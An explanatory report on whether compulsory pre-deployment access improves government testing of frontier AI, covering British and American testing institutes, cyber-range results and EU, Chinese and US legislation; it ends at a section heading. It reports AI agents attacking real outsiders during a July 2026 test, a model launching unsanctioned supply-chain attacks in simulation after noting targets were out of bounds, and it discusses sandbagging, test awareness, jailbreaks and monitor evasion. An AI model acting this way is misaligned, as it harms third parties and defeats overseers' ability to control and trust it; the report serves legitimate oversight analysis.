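# Whether Compulsory Pre-Deployment Access Makes Government AI Testing More or Less Informative

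## Government model testing and what makes a test informative

A small number of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Government institutes in Britain and the United States get access to some of these models to test them before release. Most of this pre-deployment access is voluntary, and a developer may withdraw it without legal penalty. Several laws and bills would make access compulsory and penalize developers who refused.

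Compulsory access would make it harder for companies to turn government testers away, but it might not make the tests more informative. A company that is legally required to admit testers may prepare its model and talk to them differently from a company that invited them. No government has run the two arrangements side by side, so the evidence is indirect and comes from the institutes' record, legal texts, economic theory, experiments on models and compulsory tests in other industries.

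### Who does the testing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

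Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It is the much smaller body, with $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published tests carry the old name. Its mandate is still to make voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

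The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a classified US government assessment of cyber capabilities, separate from CAISI's testing, under a 2026 executive order. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its first release to selected partners.

### What happens in a test

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes how staff write and review the experiments, the scoring rules and even a draft of the report before they get access to a model, because its release may be close by then. Once the developer gives them access, they run roughly three kinds of tests.

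Capability tests measure what the model can do. Some are sets of questions, for example on chemistry or biology, and a second AI model grades the answers against rubrics that human experts wrote. Others give the model software tools and a longer task. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to find an item hidden in a target computer system, which makes success easy to score. Specialists also question the model directly. In "uplift" studies, testers check whether people do better at a task with the model than with an ordinary internet search.

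In safeguard tests, staff try to get past the model's refusals and filters. Behaviour tests concern what the model does when it has some freedom, including whether it takes steps that would limit human oversight.

How much of this a model receives depends on its early scores. AISI's 2024 plan began with a light, automated stage that would take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying results would lead to one or two weeks of partly manual work, and a large jump in ability would lead to several weeks with full expert teams. Testing in stages saves money, but a model with a misleadingly low early score may never reach the more thorough tests that would have corrected it. AISI lists this as an open problem.

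The findings go to others in government and, before release, to the developer, so that it can fix weak safeguards. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists national security partners and international counterparts among the recipients of AISI's results, and the institute's chief technology officer is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In the United States, an interagency group of security experts has a similar role. Neither body issues licences. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that they are meant to help governments decide whether, when and how to intervene. The trade association techUK (2024) noted that the developer still decides whether to release a model. Since information is nearly all that the tests produce, a change in the law that reduced it would be a real loss even if it brought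 in more models for testing.

### What a developer can let a tester see

A model may score low on a dangerous task for several reasons. It may lack the ability, or have it and refuse. The tester may have prompted it badly, or given it too little computing time or the wrong tools. The developer's training or the model's own conduct may also have held the score down. Different kinds of access help testers tell these explanations apart. The list below draws on the classification in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which is based on company reports and earlier research.

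| Kind of access | What the tester can do | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send prompts and read the answers | What a member of the public could obtain |
| A safeguards-off version | Use a copy without the filters or refusals added for the public | Whether the model is unable to do a task or merely declines |
| The model's written reasoning | Read the working that the model produces before its answer | Whether a failure looks like confusion, refusal or deliberate underperformance |
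| Extra training | Train the model further on the tester's own examples | Whether a modest push brings out a hidden ability |
| The weights and internal activity | Inspect or alter the numbers that make up the model, and its internal signals as it runs | Whether the model holds knowledge that its answers do not show |
| Facts about training | Learn what material the developer used or left out, and how its own tests came out | Where to look, and how far to trust a surprising score |

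Ordinary queries alone are a weak test, because no one can try more than a small fraction of the possible prompts. The results therefore depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, a larger computing budget or extra training. Charnock and colleagues report from earlier studies that looking inside a model can reveal dangerous abilities that queries miss altogether. Developers can allow this without handing over a copy of the weights, by having testers work through a controlled interface or at the developer's premises.

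The length of access also matters. According to the same account, testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, and periods of about a week have been common. "Depth of access" refers to how much of the model, its reasoning and its training history a tester sees, and for how long.

Deeper access creates risks for the developer's secrets and for the public. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its cyber tests with open internet access and some filters switched off. In July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*, AI agents in one such test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Developers who hesitate to hand over an unfiltered model may be protecting themselves, but they are sometimes right about the danger.

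### How far a result should move a belief

A test is informative if its result should change the tester's estimate of what the model can or will do. The size of the change depends on how likely the tester thought it was beforehand that the model had a dangerous property, on the test's sensitivity (the chance that it flags a model with that property), and on its false-alarm rate (the chance that it flags a model without it).

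An example shows how these fit together; all its figures are invented. Before testing, the tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can give serious help with a cyberattack. The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Picture 1,000 models like this one. Of the 200 that have the ability, the test flags 180 and passes 20. Of the 800 that lack it, the test wrongly flags 80 and passes 720. Altogether 740 models pass, and 20 of them are dangerous:

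chance of danger after a pass = 20 / (20 + 720) ≈ 2.7%

A pass has cut the chance from 20% to about 2.7%, which is a good deal of reassurance for one test.

Now suppose that the developer has prepared the model in a way that leaves its ability alone but lowers the test's sensitivity to 50%. The test passes 100 of the 200 dangerous models, along with the same 720 harmless ones:

chance of danger after a pass = 100 / (100 + 720) ≈ 12%

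The pass is still informative, but much less so. The same change weakens a flag less, lowering the chance of danger after a flag from about 69% to about 56%. If sensitivity fell to 10%, equal to the false-alarm rate, the chance of danger after a pass would be 20%, the same as before the test.

A developer's preparation of a model makes the test less informative, but a tester who knows about the preparation can allow for this. Otherwise, the tester will keep reading a pass as 2.7% when the correct figure is 12%, and may report the wrong figure to ministers. Knowing how a developer prepared a model is therefore useful apart from any test score.

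Compulsion does, however, increase coverage, the share of relevant models that are tested at all. Suppose half of the 1,000 developers volunteer for the test with 90% sensitivity, while under compulsion all of them submit but preparation has cut sensitivity to 50%. The voluntary scheme catches 90 of the 200 dangerous models and the compulsory one catches 100, though each pass under compulsion deserves less trust. If 60% had volunteered, the voluntary scheme would have caught more. These figures assume that developers who decline have models no more dangerous than the rest, which may well be false.

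Nobody has such exact figures for real models. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it was far from being able to claim that its methods drew out the most a determined user could get from a model. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", because a small computing budget can make a capable model look weak. Even a very sensitive test measures only the model under controlled conditions, while the harm from releasing it also depends on who uses it and what obstacles they face.

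### Four powers inside the word "compulsory"

A law on testing can include a duty to give access, a duty to answer questions, a power to block release, and penalties. Lawmakers can adopt any of these without the others. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in current law and puts model access, safety evidence before release, and the power to stop a model under separate headings. The distinction matters because each provision could affect the information from testing differently.

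A duty to give access primarily affects coverage, because developers can no longer refuse. Its effect on the depth of testing depends on how the law is written. According to NIST, American developers already "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a statute required only ordinary query access and a company gave no more than that, testers might be worse off than they are now.

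A duty to answer questions helps a tester interpret results. In the invented example, the company's answers might reveal that sensitivity had dropped to 50%. But the tester has to know what to ask. AISI says it needs, among other things, regular technical discussions with the company's experts, including on how best to elicit the model's abilities. A government can compel an answer more easily than it can compel an engineer to volunteer that the model does far better with a particular tool.

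The power to block release does not directly give testers more information, but it changes the consequences of a result for the developer. A developer that keeps the final decision faces only some repair work and perhaps embarrassment after an unwelcome finding. When a finding could hold up a product, the developer benefits from a pass whether or not the model deserves one. However, if release depended on convincing the government, a company with good evidence of safety would have a strong reason to produce it.

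Penalties can have different effects depending on what they punish. A fine for refusing access raises coverage, and a fine for false statements makes a developer's answers more believable. But punishing a company for test results, or for dangers it already knew about, could discourage it from looking for dangers.

### Three routes from the law to the result

Compulsion can alter what a government learns through what the developer discloses, how the developer prepares the model, and how the model itself behaves.

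Disclosure covers the model, the depth of access and the developer's account of its own work. A company can mislead without stating anything false, for instance by reporting only results from the version with safeguards on. Those results can make the model look safer than it would once someone had bypassed its filters, which Charnock and colleagues give as one reason for testers to see full internal reports.

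Preparation is harder to judge, because much of it is welcome. If a developer strengthens its safeguards because it expects them to be tested, the test has served its purpose. Teaching to the test, by contrast, raises the result without changing what the test is meant to measure. For example, a company might train a model to refuse the exact questions it expects while leaving it willing to answer close variants. AISI guards against this by keeping part of its method private and asking for guarantees that developers will not log its prompts. Preparation can also become strategic underperformance, usually called sandbagging, in which the developer or the model itself deliberately lowers the test score. A developer could train a model to fail at certain dangerous tasks under test conditions, so that the score no longer reflected what the model could do elsewhere.

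One problem for testing is evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it acts on this. A model that recognises a test might behave more carefully than it would with the public, deliberately underperform (sandbag), or carry on as usual. Test environments can contain many clues. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described putting an open-source AI agent in a closed test environment on its research platform. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

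This last route may not depend on the law at all. A model can recognise a test from the prompts, the software and the artificial look of the tasks, which are the same whether access is voluntary or compulsory. A legal right to read the model's reasoning or examine its internal activity could help a tester notice that the model had recognised the test, but it would not prevent that recognition.

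## The record of voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

Voluntary testing began with promises to politicians. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. That November, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, a larger group of companies and governments agreed that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. The agreement had no legal force, so a company that withdrew risked little more than bad publicity.

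Outsiders could not easily tell how well developers were keeping their promises. In February 2024 AISI reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing. Three months later the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in a report on the governance of AI that it was concerned by "suggestions" that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and to publish the developer's reasons. Because the committee referred only to "suggestions", the passage is better evidence of patchy access than of a refusal by any particular company.

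AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. The results covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities and the strength of safeguards, but AISI referred to the five models by colour instead of by name. Simple tricks got past the safeguards of all five, but the public could not tell which companies had made the models.

### The first agreements and joint tests

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and to share access and findings. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The two institutes then ran two joint pre-deployment tests. They published their results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December,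 in both cases after the model's release.

On a set of 40 public cyber challenges, o1 solved 45%, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. The difference is four challenges, which suggests progress but is too small to measure it precisely. When the American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most of them worked. Voluntary agreements gave the British and American institutes access to the same unreleased models, but both institutes warned that their time and resources had been limited.

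The volume of testing then grew. By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that month, draws on evaluations going back to November 2023. The institute also expanded its work with companies through a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026.

CAISI signed its own agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in the same month. When NIST announced them, it gave a total of more than 40 evaluations, but this is not a count of pre-deployment tests, because the agreements also provide for tests after release. The announcement does not name the models, include any results or give the number of models that came with reduced safeguards.

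NIST says CAISI renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. It lists several purposes for the new agreements, including "driving voluntary product improvements" and informing the government about international competition in AI. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and NIST describes them as flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances. This flexibility lets officials ask for a new kind of access without waiting for a legislature, but it would also let a later administration accept less access or a company offer less.

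### Flaws that developers repaired

The best evidence that cooperation has practical benefits comes from work on security flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI described CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and uses a computer on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand the system's architecture, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new weaknesses, but OpenAI's engineers at first believed that other protections made them impossible to exploit. CAISI's staff then combined the weaknesses with a method of misleading the model, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

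AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models without some of the protections, and the reasoning of the monitor that checks for dangerous requests. Anthropic described similar work with the two institutes, in which testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many requests. Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards in response.

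The testers and engineers worked together more closely than they would in an inspection, and the company's knowledge of its own system made the attacks better. AISI has since extended this work to safeguards used inside the companies. In July 2026 it described trying to defeat the monitors that frontier developers use internally to watch their own models. A company that gave only what a contract or statute required could have withheld much of this cooperation while still providing access to a model.

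These are also the cases in which cooperation should work best, because a developer wants to know how attackers can break into its product and can usually fix the fault without delaying anything. The evidence of success comes largely from the companies themselves, which have no reason to dwell on reports they received and did not act on. The 2025 work offers little evidence of how the same developers would behave if a finding could stop a launch.

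### Cyber tests in 2026

The institutes' most detailed public numbers come from tests of hacking ability. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April and kept from general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

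The other exercise used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to work through. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, ending with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

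AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the range had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The score may be too low, because the model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing. The model also failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part that imitates ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones.

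A month later AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is harder to dismiss because no model had finished that range before.

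By December, AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) noted that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also noted that a setup error had given the model a head start and that no security team was watching the simulated network.

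| Published | Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
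| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI needed the developers' help to get most of these figures. The public could not buy Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's public models have filters designed to block this sort of activity. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with those safeguards off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the same models.

Repeated access was also useful. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower. By mid-May that finding was out of date, but a tester with access only at launch would still have been reporting it.

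### The July 2026 incident and the tester's own fitness

Deep access also depends on whether the tester can be trusted with it. The July 2026 incident happened while the AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. AISI later found that in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against outsiders on the live internet. It catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of a single line of activity by one agent, so they should not be counted as 19 separate failures. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

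AISI was responsible for several of the causes. It had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and it had no live monitoring of the test. The activity started on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means. OpenAI's account of the tests added that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and some that they could not, but did not specify what internet use was allowed. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open access with weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

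Other facts count in AISI's favour. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. No agent broke out of the closed environment that separated the test from AISI's other systems. On 4 August, a week after the discovery, the institute published an account that was frank about its mistakes, and it planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Other testers had the same problem. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two independent testers had disclosed cases that same day, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported their own incidents.

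AISI then tightened its controls on internet access, started building live monitoring, and added checks that the tasks could be solved in the intended way. An update on 1 October described the changes so far and the remaining work.

While access is voluntary, a tester has some reason to be careful because it could lose that access. A legal right to the same access would remove that pressure, and something else, such as required security standards for the tester, would have to replace it. But the incident was also informative. AISI wrote that it had never before seen such clear signs of risk from autonomy and deception in the real world, and it saw them in models whose filters the developers had allowed it to switch off.

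### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In its next major test, AISI tried to find out how common this behaviour was without putting anyone at risk. In August OpenAI had paused some of its internal work with its new model, GPT-6 Astra, until security improved, and promised to let government agencies test the model. AISI tested it before its public release and published the results on 28 September.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated Astra's entire environment, so nothing it did could reach a real system. The technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), describes 100 model-written scenarios in which Astra faced a difficult cyber test, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by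 accident. The team ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns. OpenAI gave AISI a version with full access to the model's written reasoning, and AISI ran it with the cyber filters off.

AISI tested whether the models would attack outside software projects that had nothing to do with their task. GPT-6 Astra carried an attack through to its most serious stage in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, although AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs used up their budget before reaching that stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

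AISI designed the scenarios to draw out the behaviour, so the percentages do not estimate how often it would occur in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more useful, because the older models faced the same kind of scenarios. AISI also added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios where Astra had attacked most often, this reduced the attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Most of the attacks in those scenarios therefore depended on loose instructions.

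Access to Astra's reasoning made the result much easier to interpret. In some runs Astra attacked a target after writing that the target was out of bounds. Testers could not have distinguished this from an honest misreading of the rules if they had seen only its actions. On the same ten scenarios, the model asked for permission in 82% of runs and always got an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated that message as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it.

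AISI had moved from a live test that endangered outsiders to a simulated one, which the model could sometimes recognise as a simulation. Souly and colleagues name this awareness as the main possible limitation. They think it may explain some of the behaviour, but they still find the results concerning.

AISI and OpenAI cooperated closely in this case, and the findings were unflattering to OpenAI. This is some evidence against the idea that a voluntary tester must keep a developer happy. It is only one case, though, and AISI published after the model had gone on sale, when the findings could still embarrass OpenAI but not delay the launch.

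### Access lost and regained in autumn 2026

In the same weeks, AISI did not get pre-release access to another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI before release, although it had given access to similar American organisations. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests.

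Anthropic did not publicly confirm a reason. The obvious guesses are the July incident, in which an earlier Mythos model was responsible for most of the actions, and the export restrictions the US government briefly placed on Anthropic's strongest models in June. Only the timing supports either guess. British officials told the *Financial Times* that they worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The Cabinet Office publicly replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and others, and cited the GPT-6 Astra test as an example.

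On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), citing *Politico*, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official justified the request by saying that the companies were American, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

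The official's explanation is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, unless the policy only set the order of testing. Such a rule would not necessarily exclude AISI. But if the American tests finish just before launch, the rule effectively excludes AISI by leaving it no time for its own.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request, leaving developers free to give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, said that representatives for Trump and the two companies had not immediately responded to questions. The administration gave no public reason for the change.

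Voluntary agreement failed in two ways that autumn. With Mythos 5.1, the company reportedly made the decision itself, and a legal duty could in principle have overridden it. In the later case, both companies were responding to a request from their own government, so a British duty to hand over the models would have left them to choose between British law and that request. Any bill that responds to these events faces the same difficulty. A British duty would probably have strengthened AISI's claim to access, but it could not have guaranteed that AISI got the models in time.

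### Models that anyone can download

Governments don't need a developer's permission to test a model once the developer has publicly released its weights. They can test their own copy for as long as they like, train it further, and inspect its internals however they choose. Several strong Chinese models have publicly available weights, and both institutes have tested them.

In September 2025 CAISI compared several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers, without any extra filters that DeepSeek's app might have, so the result is a good guide to what someone could do with a downloaded copy but a less reliable guide to what ordinary users of the app would encounter.

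In 2026 AISI estimated that two recent open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. In a joint preliminary assessment published in July 2026, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

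This helps a government estimate when an ability now confined to a few closed models will be available to everyone. But a comparison with closed models is only as reliable as the measurements of those models, and the most thorough of these depend on cooperation from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

More time and computing power cannot remove some of the limits on testing an open model. Testers can see how the model behaves, but they may lack the training details and engineers' advice that would help them interpret a surprising score. Testing also usually starts after release, when other people already have copies and a fix cannot reach all of them.

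Open models are therefore the closest the record comes to access without consent. Testers get complete control of the model but little of the developer's knowledge. A law that required a company to provide only the model could leave testers in a similar position, though they would have the model before its release.

### Limits of the published record

There is little public information about much of the testing. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, yet by late October 2026 its blog had fewer than a dozen posts about tests of a named model. Ministers, security agencies and developers may have learned a great deal from the other tests. The published cases could be the most striking ones, or the ones that developers and security officials were willing to make public.

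The models that developers offer for testing are not a random sample. The best-documented refusal does not fit the invented figures in the previous section, which assumed that developers who decline have models no more dangerous than the rest. Oral (2026), in *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, described Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most capable model for cyber security and biology. Anthropic had limited it to selected organisations, which reduced the danger to the public, but a tester studying the upper limits of ability would have wanted access to it more than to most models. Coverage can be limited even when no developer refuses. AISI's Zero Energy results in December were for OpenAI models only, and the institute said it expected to test other companies' models in the future.

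The record also has no comparison group. No frontier developer has had to submit a model to either institute under threat of a penalty, so nobody can check whether the reports would have been better or worse under compulsion. Comparing one year with another does not help much, because the models, the tests and the testers' skills all changed. Comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI does not help much either, because the models differ as well as the terms of access. A fair comparison would test the same model twice, once with what the developer chose to provide and once with what the tester demanded.

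## What existing laws and proposed bills would compel

Laws and bills specify in some detail what a developer would have to hand over, but they differ widely. European officials can demand the same access that a company's own engineers have. One American bill would give government testers a model's files and three weeks to study them, but no information about how the developer trained it. Several of the American proposals would also let the developer decide whether to release the model, whatever the tests found.

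### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, three powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, and call on a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to demand information as the foundation of the other two. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and providers can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers as well as for failing to respond.

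Under Article 92, whose wording the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Commission can evaluate a model only on two grounds. Either the information it got under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or it is investigating systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific panel. Neither ground depends on when a model is released, so a company can release a model in Europe that the Commission has never evaluated. The Act therefore does not create routine pre-deployment testing of the kind that AISI does by agreement.

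Once the Commission has grounds, it can request extensive access. Its power to evaluate took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Two weeks earlier, it had adopted rules for using that power in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation lists the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. Access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission may also set minimum connection speeds, so a provider could not grant access over a connection too slow for thorough testing.

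The same regulation lets the Commission require a provider to turn off any logging of what the testers did. AISI asks developers for a similar guarantee but cannot enforce it.

Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. This would cover a filter left on, supposedly by mistake, or a strict limit on the number of queries. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that the developer had trained to do badly in tests. The Commission would then have complete access to a misleading model, and would have to rely on its questions about training to discover that the model was misleading.

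When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This protects the independence of the result, but it could also count against the people who know frontier models best, since outside testers usually learn about these models by working with the companies.

The Commission can order urgent interim measures, including a block on making a model available, only if it makes a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage. A worrying test result alone is not enough. If a company avoids a penalty by giving misleading information, the Commission can reopen the case.

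The process becomes much more formal once a fine is possible. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings in writing, and must prove that whoever answers is authorized to do so. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see documents on the Commission's file, and anyone who volunteers documents for the proceedings accepts that those lawyers and experts may see them. A company facing a large fine ought to have such protections, but it is hard to imagine OpenAI's engineers and CAISI's staff working out the ChatGPT Agent attack together under these rules. That kind of cooperation with the Commission depends largely on whether it can keep ordinary technical conversations separate from enforcement.

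By early December the Commission had held these powers for only four months. The regulation shows how much access a legislature can require by law, but the quality of the resulting tests is still unknown.

### China's assessments before launch

China has gone further in making assessment a condition of launch. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

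In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published test rules in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A company must compile a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company must also compile at least 500 questions that its model should refuse. Assessors draw at least 300 of these, and the model must refuse at least 95%. A company could pass this refusal test by making its model refuse everything, so the rules also cap refusals at 5% on questions the model should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

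A company can prepare for this test in detail because it knows the risk categories and pass marks and writes its own question bank. Officials also ask their own questions. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, a *Financial Times* report from July 2024, described how developers prepared for these by removing sensitive material from the training data, compiling lists of forbidden keywords and adding filters that replaced unwelcome answers as they appeared. An employee at one company said that it failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked other companies for advice, and passed on the second attempt after months of guessing and adjusting.

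These accounts come from a handful of employees, so they do not show how common each practice is, but they do show companies changing the filters around a model to pass. That may be a success for a regulator that mainly cares what the public sees, because the public also sees the filtered service. A government would learn very little from the result about whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack. The Chinese rules mostly concern content, including political content, so they are a poor guide to what compulsory tests of dangerous abilities would find, but better evidence of how companies respond when a launch depends on a known pass mark.

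### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme run by the Energy Department. On request, they would have to provide the code, training data, weights and detailed information about the model's training and design. A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

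The duty covers systems that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and it applies once a developer takes steps to start such a training run. Officials could therefore ask questions months before there was a finished model to test. But the bill sets no minimum testing period before release, so a developer could answer requests promptly and still leave testers very little time.

The programme would have to use attacks at least as strong as those expected in the real world and, where feasible, arrange "blind model evaluations", which the bill does not define. The bill's definition of "scheming behavior" includes an AI system hiding its true capabilities, so the Energy Department would have to check whether the model itself was strategically underperforming. With the weights and training data, it would have better tools for this than most voluntary testers.

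S. 2938 has no pass mark. A developer that cooperated could release its model even after a terrible result, though it would have a formal report of the risks. This removes much of the reason to cheat on any one test, but the results could still hurt the industry. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to draw on the tests to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and the recommendation would have to cover licensing. The programme would also develop options for managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation. A developer might reasonably worry that its frank answers would later be used to justify licensing. Since licensing would burden its competitors too, this worry is probably weaker than it would be if a bad result could block its own launch.

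In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

### Warner's two bills

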